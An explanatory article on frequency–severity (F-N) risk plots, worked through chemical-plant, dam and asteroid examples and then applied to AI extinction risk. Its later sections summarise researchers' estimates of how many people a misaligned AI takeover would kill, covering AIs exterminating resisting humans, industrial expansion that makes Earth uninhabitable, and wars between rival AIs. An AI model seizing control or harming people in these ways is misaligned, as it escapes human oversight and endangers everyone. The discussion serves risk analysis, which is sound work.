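# Showing extinction and loss of control on frequency–severity plots

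## What does a frequency–severity plot show, and what does a criterion line on it demand?

A frequency–severity plot shows how often an activity is likely to cause accidents of different sizes. The horizontal axis shows the number of people killed, N, and the vertical axis shows a frequency per year. Engineers and regulators use such plots for dams, chemical works and other installations where one accident could kill many people. They usually compare the result with a criterion line, a limit drawn on the same axes. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), part of a US federal dam agency's risk manual, traces the practice to the UK Atomic Energy Authority in the 1960s and to the "Farmer curve", a limit on how often a nuclear plant could release radioactive iodine.

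In principle, the same plot could show risks from artificial intelligence, up to human extinction. How useful it would be depends on how analysts build the curve and what they mean by the criterion line.

### From a list of accidents to a curve

A hypothetical chemical plant has five possible fatal accidents. An analyst has estimated the death toll of each one and its frequency f, which is how many times it happens per year on average. A frequency of 0.02 means one accident every 50 years on average.

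| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency of this accident (f) | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) | f × N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic cloud over the town at night | 500 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.005 |
| Toxic cloud over nearby houses by day | 100 | 0.00006 | 0.00007 | 0.006 |
| Storage tank explosion | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.00057 | 0.010 |
| Fire in the loading bay | 4 | 0.003 | 0.00357 | 0.012 |
| Leak at a valve | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02357 | 0.020 |
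| Total | | | | 0.053 |

The column headed F gives the F-N curve, which is the yearly frequency of events that kill N *or more* people. To fill it in, the analyst sorts the accidents by death toll and adds up their frequencies, starting with the largest toll. An accident that kills 500 people also kills at least 100, so the night-time cloud counts towards every row below its own. The Bureau of Reclamation builds its curves the same way. In its worked example, a dam has twelve possible failure sequences, and the running total rises from 0.0000142 a year at 225 deaths to 0.00041 a year at 15.

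The plant's curve descends to the right in steps. It stays level at 0.00007 from 21 deaths to 100, then drops to 0.00001 and stays level until 500, where it ends. A long level stretch, or plateau, means that the analyst's list contains no accidents, or almost none, with death tolls in that range.

Both axes are normally logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. Linear axes would squeeze most of the curve into a corner, because the plant's frequencies differ by a factor of more than 2,000. But a logarithmic axis has no zero, so it cannot show an event that kills nobody.

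An f-N plot shows each of the same five accidents as a dot at its death toll and frequency, without adding up their frequencies. The daytime cloud is at 100 deaths and 0.00006, a little below the F-N curve's value of 0.00007 at that toll. The Bureau of Reclamation uses only f-N plots because it has found that decision makers understand them more easily, while the US Army Corps of Engineers also uses F-N curves for the extra information.

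Dots have two weaknesses, though. First, splitting one accident into ten variants, each a tenth as frequent, lowers every dot tenfold but leaves the F-N curve unchanged. (The Bureau guards against this by also plotting a dot for the whole facility.) Second, a dot averages over different outcomes. The Bureau draws one dot per type of failure, at the average death toll of its possible outcomes. In its worked example, one type of failure kills either 34 people or 225, but its dot is plotted at 43 deaths, a toll that no sequence in the table produces. The F-N curve for the same dam has separate steps at 34 and 225, which is a good reason to prefer the curve when outcomes are far apart.

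### Frequency, probability and expected deaths

F is a frequency and not a probability, and over long periods the two come apart. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of none in t years is exp(−F × t), so the chance of at least one is

p = 1 − exp(−F × t).

At the invented plant, accidents with at least one death have a frequency of 0.02357 a year. That is an average of 0.71 accidents over 30 years, but the probability of at least one is only 0.51, because some 30-year periods contain more than one. For rare events the average and the probability are nearly equal. For the 500-death accident, both are about 0.0003 over 30 years. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, treats the yearly values as probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are as small as 0.01.

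The formula can be rearranged as F = −ln(1 − p)/t, which is useful for AI because forecasters tend to give the chance that something happens by a certain year. A 10% chance over 30 years corresponds to a constant frequency of about 0.0035 a year. For an event that can happen only once, such as extinction, F must mean the chance per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet.

The curve also contains the average number of deaths per year, or expected fatalities. The direct way to find this number is to multiply each accident's frequency by its toll and add the products, which gives 0.053 for the plant. The same number comes out of the curve by adding up its height at every whole number of deaths:

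expected fatalities = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + … + F(H),

where H is the largest possible toll. The reason is a matter of counting. An accident that kills four people is included in F(1), F(2), F(3) and F(4), so its frequency enters the sum four times, once for each death. The plant's curve bears this out.

| Death tolls | Number of values | F at each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02357 | 0.02357 |
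| 2 to 4 | 3 | 0.00357 | 0.01071 |
| 5 to 20 | 16 | 0.00057 | 0.00912 |
| 21 to 100 | 80 | 0.00007 | 0.00560 |
| 101 to 500 | 400 | 0.00001 | 0.00400 |
| Total | 500 | | 0.05300 |

The identity also holds for the Bureau of Reclamation's dam. Adding up the heights of its curve gives 0.0202 deaths a year, the same figure the Bureau gets by multiplying each sequence's frequency by its deaths and summing the results.

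TU Delft notes that expected fatalities equal the area under the F-N curve, but this holds only on linear axes. On logarithmic axes, the stretch from 101 to 500 deaths is about as wide as the stretch from 1 to 5, yet it covers 400 terms of the sum for expected fatalities instead of five. A reader who judges by eye will therefore underestimate how much the right-hand end of the plot adds to the total, and the error grows the further right the curve runs.

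### The criterion line

A criterion line has the form

F = C / N^a.

The line is straight on logarithmic axes because log F = log C − a × log N. C, the highest tolerable frequency of accidents with one or more deaths, sets the line's height, and the exponent a sets its slope. A curve fails if it rises above the line at any point. Each step of the staircase is level while the line keeps falling, so it is enough to check the right-hand end of each step, where N equals the toll of a listed accident.

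With a slope of 1, a tenfold larger death toll requires a tenfold lower frequency. F × N then equals C everywhere on the line, so an accident that kills 100 people is as close to the limit as one that kills a single person but happens a hundred times as often. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, another chapter of the same textbook, calls this slope risk-neutral and a slope of 2 risk-averse. With a slope of 2, a tenfold larger toll requires a hundredfold lower frequency. The usual justification for the steeper slope is that the public minds a thousand deaths in one explosion more than a thousand deaths in separate road accidents.

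Whether a plant meets the criterion can depend on the slope chosen. Suppose a regulator sets C at 0.03 for the invented plant. With a slope of 1, the plant passes at every death toll. At 500 deaths, for example, the limit is 0.00006 and the curve is at 0.00001. With a slope of 2, the plant still passes at one death but fails at four, where the limit is 0.0019 and the curve is at 0.0036. The ratio of the curve to the limit then grows with the toll, and at 500 deaths the curve is about 83 times the limit.

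A criterion line might come from a company's view of what it could survive. *Risk Criteria* (Lewis, 2007), a paper by a consultant to the oil and gas industry, describes a hypothetical company that thinks it could not survive accidents with 10 or more deaths more often than once in 10 years, or accidents with 100 or more deaths more often than once in 300 years. Between those two points, the frequency falls thirtyfold while the number of deaths rises tenfold, a slope of about 1.5. If the company runs 30 facilities and divides its tolerance equally among them, each facility gets a line 30 times lower with the same slope. C therefore can't be interpreted without knowing whose accidents the line covers.

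Neither slope limits expected fatalities directly. *F-N Criterion lines*, by the risk consultant Høj, shows this with a calculation. On a slope-1 line with C = 0.01, a facility with a single possible accident that just meets the limit has 0.01 expected deaths a year, whatever the size of the accident. A facility whose curve touches the same line at every whole number of deaths up to 1,000 also just meets the limit, but it has 0.075 expected deaths a year, seven and a half times as many. The difference follows from the identity, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/1,000 comes to about 7.5.

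Høj also shows how much weight a steeper slope puts on large accidents. He starts from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing one death. A slope of 2 in effect multiplies that value by the number of deaths in the accident, so each death in a 100-death accident counts as 700 million francs. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the implied extra harm beyond the deaths themselves is nearly 7 trillion francs, at a time when the world's yearly output was below 100 trillion. These figures support Høj's advice to estimate the wider damage of large accidents openly instead of hiding it in a slope.

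### Three zones, and who uses them

Regulators often use two lines, which divide the plot into three zones. This scheme owes much to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, in which Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set it out in 2001. Above the upper line a risk is intolerable, and HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. Below the lower line a risk is broadly acceptable, comparable to risks that people treat as trivial in daily life. Between the lines a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting any further safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

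HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, gave rough numbers for the test. It set the lower boundary 100 times lower than the upper one. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that operators near the upper boundary should spend up to ten times the benefit. If the slope-1 line is the upper boundary, the invented plant's curve lies in the middle zone at every death toll. A measure that prevented all five accidents for 30 years would save 1.6 lives on average, worth about £2.6 million. Even at a factor of ten, the operator could refuse the measure if it cost more than about £26 million.

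These lines have less legal force than the word "intolerable" suggests. For accidents with many deaths, the same guidance labelled the top zone "uncomfortably high", and HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions because of such group risks alone. Dutch authorities use a line for industrial installations such as chemical plants and fuelling stations. They must justify accepting an installation that exceeds the line, and must still argue that the risk is acceptable when an installation doesn't exceed it. The Bureau of Reclamation treats its guidelines as advisory and sees little difference between a risk just under the line and one just over it. Lewis also found that regulators' upper limits differed by a factor of more than 100.

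### Loss of control, takeover, extinction and disempowerment

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. It may be brief and confined to one company's computers, or permanent and global. AI takeover is the extreme case, in which misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals conflict with what people want) hold effectively all power. Extinction is the death of every human, although some expert surveys also count a population below 5,000. Disempowerment means that people permanently lose control over their future, whether or not many die.

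Of these, only extinction has a fixed death toll, with N equal to the world population of about 8 billion. A takeover could kill everyone, a few thousand people, or in theory nobody. Many people would rank disempowerment without deaths among the worst things that could happen, but it can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis of deaths because such an axis has no zero.

A chemical plant's frequency–severity curve falls gradually because the same leak can kill four people or five hundred, depending on the wind, the time of day and how quickly the neighbours get away. Nearly any death toll is possible, and larger ones require more things to go wrong. Some analysts doubt that an AI that escapes human control would behave like this. They think people would either stop it early, after few deaths or none, or fail to stop it, and then it would kill nearly everyone. An analyst who agreed might draw up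 a table of scenarios with rows for one death, 50 deaths and 8 billion deaths and have none to put in between, which would leave the middle of the severity axis empty.

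## What does a point mass at the world population do to the curve?

An analyst who expects an escaped AI to kill either a few people or nearly everyone has two kinds of scenario to plot. The first is ordinary accidents, which kill one or more people and become less frequent as the death toll rises. The second is human extinction, which has only one possible death toll. Statisticians call a nonzero probability on one exact value a point mass. Its effect on the curve follows from arithmetic, whether or not loss of control really behaves this way.

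### Adding the two parts

Let S(N) be the yearly frequency of ordinary accidents that kill N or more people, let m be the yearly frequency of extinction, and let H be the world population, rounded to 8 billion. The analyst builds the F-N curve in the usual way, starting with the largest toll. Extinction comes first, so the running total starts at m. Every smaller accident then adds its own frequency, and by the time the analyst has worked down to N deaths these additions come to S(N). The curve is therefore

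F(N) = S(N) + m for 1 ≤ N ≤ H, and F(N) = 0 for N > H.

The mass raises the curve at every N because the curve shows the frequency of events with N *or more* deaths. An event that kills 8 billion people is therefore included at N = 1, N = 90 and N = 1 million. On an f-N plot, extinction would instead be one dot at the far right, at height m, and the other dots would not move.

The frequencies can be added as long as no event appears in both parts. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which proposes estimating catastrophic AI risks with methods from insurance, relies on the same property. It models each type of catastrophe as a stream of events that arrive at random at a constant average rate, with losses drawn from that type's own distribution. Adding several such streams produces another of the same general kind. The loss distribution needs little more than a finite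 average, so extinction could be included as a type whose loss is always H. The model would allow extinction to happen twice, which is impossible, but at a frequency of one in 10,000 years the chance of two arrivals in a century is only about 0.00005, so the error is too small to matter.

### A worked example

Suppose that S(N) = 10^-3/N a year and m = 10^-4 a year. Ordinary accidents with at least one death happen once in 1,000 years on average, and those with at least ten deaths once in 10,000 years. Extinction also has a frequency of once in 10,000 years. By the conversion formula, its chance over a century is 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 1%. These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not estimates.

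| Deaths (N) | Ordinary accidents, S(N) | Extinction, m | Curve, F(N) | Extinction's share of F(N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-3 | 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-3 | 9% |
| 10 | 10^-4 | 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-4 | 50% |
| 100 | 10^-5 | 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-4 | 91% |
| 10^6 | 10^-9 | 10^-4 | 1.00001 × 10^-4 | 99.999% |
| 8 × 10^9 (H) | 1.25 × 10^-13 | 10^-4 | 1.000000001 × 10^-4 | over 99.9999% |
| More than H | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

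The curve falls by a factor of 5.5 between one death and ten, but by only 9% between 100 deaths and 8 billion. It bends near N = 10, where the ordinary accidents and the point mass contribute equally, and then flattens into a plateau at height m. In general, the two contributions are equal where S(N) = m. If the ordinary accidents follow c/N, this happens at N = c/m, so a mass ten times smaller would move the bend to about 100 deaths.

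The curve flattens gradually, so the plateau has no exact starting point. On logarithmic axes, the steepness of the curve at any N equals the share of F(N) that comes from ordinary accidents. The steepness would be 1 everywhere without the mass, but with it the steepness is about 0.91 at one death, 0.5 at ten and 0.09 at 100. If the curve counts as flat only once it is within 10% of m, the plateau starts at 100 deaths.

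The last column of the table shows what share of the events at or above each size are extinction. In this example, extinction accounts for about one in eleven of all fatal events, one in two events with ten or more deaths, and all but one in 100,000 events with a million or more. So if all we know about an event is that it killed more than a million people, it almost certainly killed everyone.

The height of a plateau does not show where the mass lies. If a plot's horizontal axis stops at 10,000 deaths, the curve would look flat from about 100 deaths to the edge of the plot whether the mass was at 20,000 deaths or at 8 billion. But a mass of 10^-4 per year would add 2 expected deaths a year at 20,000 deaths and 800,000 at 8 billion.

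Expected fatalities per year are the sum of the curve's heights at every N from 1 to H. For ordinary accidents, this sum is 10^-3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/H). The part in brackets is close to the natural logarithm of H plus 0.58, or about 23.4, so ordinary accidents contribute about 0.023 deaths a year. The point mass adds 10^-4 to the height at each of the 8 billion values of N, so it contributes 800,000 deaths a year, about 34 million times as many.

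The figure of 800,000 is a long-run average that no actual year would resemble. In 99 centuries out of 100, extinction would kill nobody.

This imbalance is easy to miss on logarithmic axes. The ordinary accidents add about 0.0023 deaths a year in each tenfold stretch of the horizontal axis, while the plateau's contribution grows tenfold from one stretch to the next. Nine-tenths of the 800,000 comes from the last stretch, between 800 million and 8 billion deaths, where the curve is flat and looks the same as it does at 1,000 deaths.

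### The drop at the right-hand end

At N = H the curve is still at 10^-4. At N = H + 1 it is zero, because no event can kill more people than there are. On linear axes, the curve would end in a vertical line from 10^-4 down to the horizontal axis.

A logarithmic axis can't show the bottom of that line, because the line drops to zero and a logarithmic axis has no zero. The line runs off the bottom of the plot, so its visible length depends on where the analyst ends the axis and doesn't measure the risk. A drop from 10^-4 spans two factors of ten if the axis stops at 10^-6, and eight if it stops at 10^-12.

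All F-N curves end in a drop like this, including the invented chemical plant's, which falls from 0.00001 to zero after 500 deaths. The drop in the worked example stands out because it starts so high. Without the point mass, the curve would be at about 10^-13 when it reached H, far below the bottom of an ordinary plot, and the drop wouldn't be visible.

Some analysts plot the frequency of *more than* N deaths instead of N or more. Since deaths come in whole numbers, the new curve at N equals the old curve at N + 1. The plateau still reaches back to the left-hand edge of the plot and ends only one death earlier, at 7,999,999,999, which is too small a shift to see. But a table or computer program that evaluates the new curve at exactly H will return zero, because no event can kill more than H people. An analyst who checked only that value would miss the extinction risk. The frequency at N =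 1 also falls, from 1.1 × 10^-3 to 6 × 10^-4, because the curve no longer counts accidents with a single death.

### Why the curve seems to fail at 90 deaths

The criterion line 10^-2/N has a slope of 1. Without the mass, the example's curve is ten times below this line at every death toll, so the activity passes comfortably, but it fails once the mass is added.

| Deaths (N) | Line, 10^-2/N | Curve with the mass | Curve divided by line |
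|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 | 1.1 × 10^-3 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10^-3 | 2 × 10^-4 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 1.11 × 10^-4 | 1.11 × 10^-4 | 1 |
| 100 | 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-4 | 1.1 |
| 10^6 | 10^-8 | 10^-4 | 10,000 |
| 8 × 10^9 (H) | 1.25 × 10^-12 | 10^-4 | 80 million |

The curve meets the criterion line at exactly 90 deaths and is above it from 91 upwards. Accidents that kill about 90 people are still exactly as frequent as they were when the activity passed. The frequency of events that kill between 50 and 150 people is F(50) − F(151), and the point mass adds the same amount to both terms, so the difference is about 1.3 × 10^-5 a year with or without it. A report that the activity "fails at 90 deaths" might therefore mislead a manager into looking for accidents of about that size.

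Suppose the manager still spends heavily on preventing accidents of that size. Halving the frequency of all ordinary accidents would move the crossing point from 90 deaths to 95. Eliminating them would move it to 100, leaving a flat line at 10^-4 due entirely to extinction, and the curve would still fail. By contrast, making extinction ten times less frequent would move the crossing point to 900.

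The number 90 comes from the formula (C − c)/m, where C and c are the frequencies of the criterion line and of ordinary accidents at one death. It is the toll at which the falling criterion line reaches the height of the plateau, and no accident needs to have that toll. The invented plant showed the same effect on a small scale. With a criterion slope of 2, the plant's curve first rises above the line at three deaths, although no accident on its list kills three people. The crossing is caused by the loading-bay fire, which kills four. The gap between the crossing and its cause is one death at the plant, which would mislead nobody, but 8 billion in the worked example.

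The plot correctly shows that events with 90 or more deaths are as frequent as the line allows. Nine in ten of those events are extinction.

As with the chemical plant, the curve is best compared with the line at the right-hand end of each level stretch. The plateau ends at H, where the curve is 80 million times the limit. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, call the largest ratio of curve to line over all death tolls the intolerability of the system. It is also the factor by which a regulator would have to raise the whole line for the curve to just pass. In the example, raising the line by a factor of 80 million would put it at 800,000 fatal accidents a year at N = 1. Quoting the ratio together with the death toll at which it occurs would direct the manager to extinction rather than to accidents with 90 deaths.

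### Earlier curves with a lump or a jump

Some other F-N curves also end at a fixed maximum toll. An accident on an airliner carrying 300 people can kill at most 300 occupants. If most of its possible accidents killed either a few people or everyone aboard, the airliner's F-N curve would have a plateau and then a drop at 300. The curve for a whole airline would be smoother, because aircraft of different sizes have drops at different tolls and the combined curve falls in many small steps. The drop at H isn't smoothed this way because there is only one world population.

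The closest precedent at the scale of billions is the risk from asteroids and comets. Chapman (2002), in *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*, points out that most natural disasters have an upper limit on deaths, because they are confined to one region or because physics limits their strength. Asteroids and comets have no such limit on size, and the largest could conceivably wipe out the species. The toll still cannot exceed the number of people alive, so all impacts large enough to kill everyone have the same toll, whatever their energy, and their frequencies add up at one value of N.

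Asteroid researchers also introduced a jump well short of extinction. According to Chapman, he and the astronomer David Morrison judged in 1994 that an asteroid more than 1.5 kilometres across would threaten civilisation, perhaps killing a quarter of the world's people. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993) explain the jump in *The Impact Hazard*. An impact on land with an energy of about a million megatons of TNT would kill roughly 20 million people by its blast. But it would also throw enough dust into the stratosphere to ruin harvests around the world, and they assumed 1.5 billion deaths for impacts of that kind. They put the threshold for such effects at 500,000 megatons and estimated that an impact at least that large happens about once in 500,000 years.

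They plotted deaths against impact energy, so the jump appears there as a steep rise. Below the threshold, the worst events are tsunamis, with at most about 100 million deaths. Above it, the toll starts at 1.5 billion. Their list has no events between those two values, so an F-N curve made from their numbers is flat there, at 2 × 10^-6 a year.

Beyond the jump, this curve differs from the worked example. Morrison and his co-authors also considered an impact like the one that ended the dinosaurs, which would happen once in 100 million years and kill nearly all of the roughly 5 billion people then alive. This near-extinction lump, with a frequency of 10^-8 a year, adds only about 50 expected deaths a year, while impacts near the threshold add a few thousand. The lump adds less because, from the threshold to the dinosaur-killer, frequency falls two-hundredfold while the toll rises only about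 threefold. In the worked example, the mass is 10,000 times more frequent, and there is almost nothing between it and the small accidents.

Morrison and colleagues warned that the threshold behind the asteroid jump did not have to mean a sudden transition, and they put the uncertainty in its energy at a factor of ten either way. In a later report for NASA, *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017) simulated nearly 60 million impacts and plotted the yearly probability of at least a given number of casualties, the same kind of curve as an F-N curve. The modellers reworked an earlier model of global effects so that the share of humanity affected varied at random around a central value for each impact energy (Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues, 2017, *Ensemble Risk Assessment in Support of the 2016 NEO Science Definition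 Team*). At 600,000 megatons, the share ranges from 0 to 40%, with a central value of 20%.

The result is a steep ramp. Half of the simulated one-kilometre asteroids cause global effects, and all of those above 1.6 kilometres do. Average casualties rise from about 1.2 million for a 500-metre asteroid to 111 million at one kilometre and 936 million at two. The model now produces tolls between 100 million and 1.5 billion, which were missing from the single-threshold curve. Global effects still account for about 98% of the roughly 2,500 expected casualties a year. Most of the expected harm can therefore come from the far right of a curve that has no plateau.

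Stokes and colleagues also redrew the curve for the asteroids that telescopes would not yet have found by 2023, and for those left after a better search. All three curves show about the same probability of 10,000 or more casualties, but at a million or more they differ by a factor of about 100. Finding the large asteroids lowers the right-hand end of the curve and barely moves the left, because small impacts are so much more frequent that the large ones added little there. The same formula applies to the worked example, where the lift is visible from ten deaths upwards only because m is as large as S(10).

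Baum (2018) goes further than the NASA modellers and argues that the threshold for a global catastrophe is deeply uncertain and may not exist. If he is right, the gap in the early asteroid curve came from a simplifying assumption about how societies cope with failed harvests. A gap in a list of AI scenarios could also come from a simplification, since an analyst who lists only a minor incident and a total catastrophe will get a plateau between them whether or not intermediate disasters are possible.

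## Why might loss of control kill either few people or nearly everyone?

If something about AI makes intermediate death tolls unlikely, the empty middle is more than an artefact of a short list. In 2026 the researcher John Clark Levin argued that several things do make them unlikely. He expects a rogue superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to cause either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He was responding to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who considers intermediate tolls much more plausible. Both men call the subject highly speculative. No AI takeover has happened, so their numbers are only as good as the arguments behind them.

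### Levin's case for two clusters

Levin expects that people would fight back. For an AI to kill billions and leave the rest alive, it would have to disempower humanity almost instantly. It would also have to care about people enough to choose a probably less efficient route that spares some of them, but not enough to avoid killing billions. Otherwise, people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI before its advantage became decisive or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin sees few stable outcomes in which a large surviving population is so little trouble that the AI leaves it alone.

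Levin also thinks that defences can limit deaths until they collapse, after which deaths can rise sharply. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep deaths far lower than they would otherwise be, but deaths can jump more than tenfold once patients overwhelm the hospitals and the factories shut. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and then massacres can follow quickly. He expects the same of armies, hospitals, power grids and supply chains facing a hostile superintelligence. If they failed, people would have little protection against engineered pandemics or robots that build more robots.

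His third argument is that few combinations of an AI's capabilities and intentions would lead it to kill about half of humanity. He compares takeovers with airliner accidents. Among those with at least one death, he says, roughly half kill everyone aboard, and only a small minority kill an intermediate share such as 35% or 50%. Aircraft can hit the ground at many speeds and angles, but few combinations produce forces that kill about half the occupants. An AI's capabilities and intentions also vary widely. If people have constrained it or aligned it well enough, it kills few. A hostile AI able to kill trillions could easily kill 8 billion. An AI could also cause mass deaths unintentionally by remaking the planet's surface, because many more climates suit electronics than suit people.

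Finally, Levin doubts that a rogue AI would be rational. He says current systems that defy people have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona. A rational AI might spare humanity because doing so would take few of its resources, but Levin imagines an AI whose physics experiment overturns its understanding of the world and leads it to kill everyone, even if this greatly harms the AI itself.

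His overall estimate has three parts. The table adds death tolls for a population of 8 billion.

| Outcome | Deaths | Levin's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% of people die | Fewer than 80 million | 63% |
| Between 1% and 99% die | 80 million to 7.92 billion | 8% |
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions | More than 7.92 billion | 29% |

Levin adds that, conditional on takeover, expected fatalities are about 89% of the population. The table's three probabilities apparently aren't conditional on takeover, since they add up to 100% and seem to cover every future. If the outcomes in the middle row kill half of humanity on average, expected deaths across all futures are about 33% of the population: 29% from the last row and 4% from the middle one. Dividing 33% by the 37% chance of landing in either row gives 89%, so Levin seems to count exactly those two rows as takeovers.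 On that reading, 78% of takeovers end in extinction or close to it, 22% end in the middle row, and hardly any end with few deaths.

The top row is also wider than "relatively few deaths" suggests. It runs from no deaths to almost 80 million, about the toll of the Second World War, and covers nearly eight of the ten orders of magnitude on the plot's horizontal axis. Levin's figures support a nearly flat curve between 80 million and 8 billion deaths, where the probability of at least that many deaths falls only from 37% to 29%. Because he does not divide the top row further, his figures do not by themselves support the plateau in the worked example, which began at about 100 deaths.

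### Greenblatt's chain of estimates

Greenblatt estimates that if an AI takeover succeeds, the chance of literal extinction is about 25% and expected deaths are about 50% of the people now alive. His definitions are unusual because he includes extinction that takes up to 300 years, and he counts people as dead if an AI has rewired their brains beyond recognition without their consent.

The largest source of deaths in Greenblatt's estimate is industrial expansion. AIs with no reason to keep people alive would build mines, factories and power plants until the Earth became uninhabitable. But Greenblatt thinks sparing people would delay the expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates that this delay would lose the AIs well under one billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. An AI that cared about people only a tiny bit might therefore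 accept the delay, though it might still wreck the biosphere and house the survivors in shelters.

He sees two possible sources of such a small motive. The AI might care a little, or somebody else who cares might reward it. This other party could be an alien civilisation the AI expects to meet, or a partner in "acausal trade", a proposed kind of bargain between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return.

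Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to save people at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive fails to save them at about 20%. It could fail because the AI is impatient enough that a month's delay matters to it, because several AIs are racing one another and none can risk slowing down, or because the AI is irrational and never acts on a very minor goal. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that small motives exist and suffice. He then lowers the risk slightly because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares much more, enough to use over a thousandth of its resources on people, and because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, which includes a 15% chance of extinction.

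Two other causes matter less. An AI might want to kill people, or to change them in ways that amount to killing them, because training data full of humans gave it odd preferences about them. Someone might also harm people to carry out a threat against a third party who cares about them. Greenblatt thinks such motives are unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the humans now alive.

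The takeover itself could kill a majority of people or almost nobody. A weaker AI has more reason to kill because it is less sure of winning, and an AI with incomplete control might kill survivors to keep its power. Earlier failed attempts could also kill many people. With more rogue AIs, it is more likely that one would gain from something like a pandemic. But an AI may want human allies for a while, which would give it a reason to spare people.

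| Cause of death, given takeover | Chance that many die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | about 30% |
| Active motives to kill | 8% | 4% | not given |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not caused extinction | not given | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | not given | about 25% | about 50% |

The 25% total for extinction is slightly higher than the three causes imply. If they are independent, the chance that at least one leads to extinction is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 22.5%. In the 75% of takeovers without extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. This adds about 26 percentage points to the expected death toll, bringing it to roughly half of humanity.

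His account of industrial expansion gives weight to outcomes between few deaths and extinction. Of its 30 points of expected deaths, 15 come from extinction, about 7 from outcomes in which a high fraction of people die but some survive, and another 7 or so from outcomes in which a smaller fraction die.

### Would a small motive be enough?

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), argued along similar lines in 2023. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that most people die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20%, with 11 of those 20 points coming from takeover. By these estimates, about half of takeovers would kill most people (11/22), which agrees with his statement that there is "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of billions of deaths.

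One reader pointed out that the 11% covers only deaths within ten years, while the 22% has no such limit, so the true share must be somewhat higher. Adding three percentage points for later deaths would raise it to 64%. Christiano said elsewhere that he places almost all the takeover risk within those ten years, so the correction is probably small. It is also well within his own error, since he asked readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. By "most" he meant more than half, so his figures don't distinguish extinction from the deaths of 5 billion people.

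Christiano estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's yearly resources is about $100, and he thought people would spend far more than that on goals such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He thought an AI might kill people out of indifference, but he considered three other cases more likely. In the most likely, powerful AIs are at war with one another, and a lead of a few days decides which of them gets most of the resources. The other two are a weak AI that kills people because it cannot be sure of controlling them, and an AI with peculiar preferences, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre.

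Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose essay Christiano was criticising, disagreed about the wars. He expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would keep any fight over resources short. He also thinks that an AI that cared slightly about something like humans might build its own improved version of them and let the originals die.

Replies to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* dispute the idea that an AI with a slight preference for keeping humans alive would spare them. Even a billionth of the reachable universe is a vast number of stars, and a weak preference does not normally get a small share of the budget. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches if both are sold at the same price. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's resources however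 large the total is. Most people, he said, would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Critics replied that this trait may be peculiar to humans, and that if tiny kind motives count, tiny harmful ones should too. For example, an AI might have a slight wish to redesign the Earth in a way that happens to kill its inhabitants.

Greenblatt partly conceded in that discussion, raising his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%. He put the chance of "something which is effectively like extinction" at perhaps 25%. If the second figure refers to expansion alone, as it seems to, combining it with his other two causes gives about 32% instead of 22.5%.

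Much of the gap between Greenblatt's and Levin's estimates depends on the preferences of AIs that could take over the world, and nobody has evidence about those preferences. Greenblatt agrees that AIs with full power and no reason to spare people would kill everyone. If small motives to spare people were never enough to make AIs do so, his estimate would move most of the way to Levin's.

### Would resistance leave only two outcomes?

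Levin's argument from resistance assumes that survivors would threaten the AI, but Christiano thought they would not threaten a very strong one. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI only slightly ahead of humanity would therefore have the strongest motive to exterminate people. But people could also do the most harm to that AI, and a long war between near equals is an obvious way to kill hundreds of millions of people without killing everyone.

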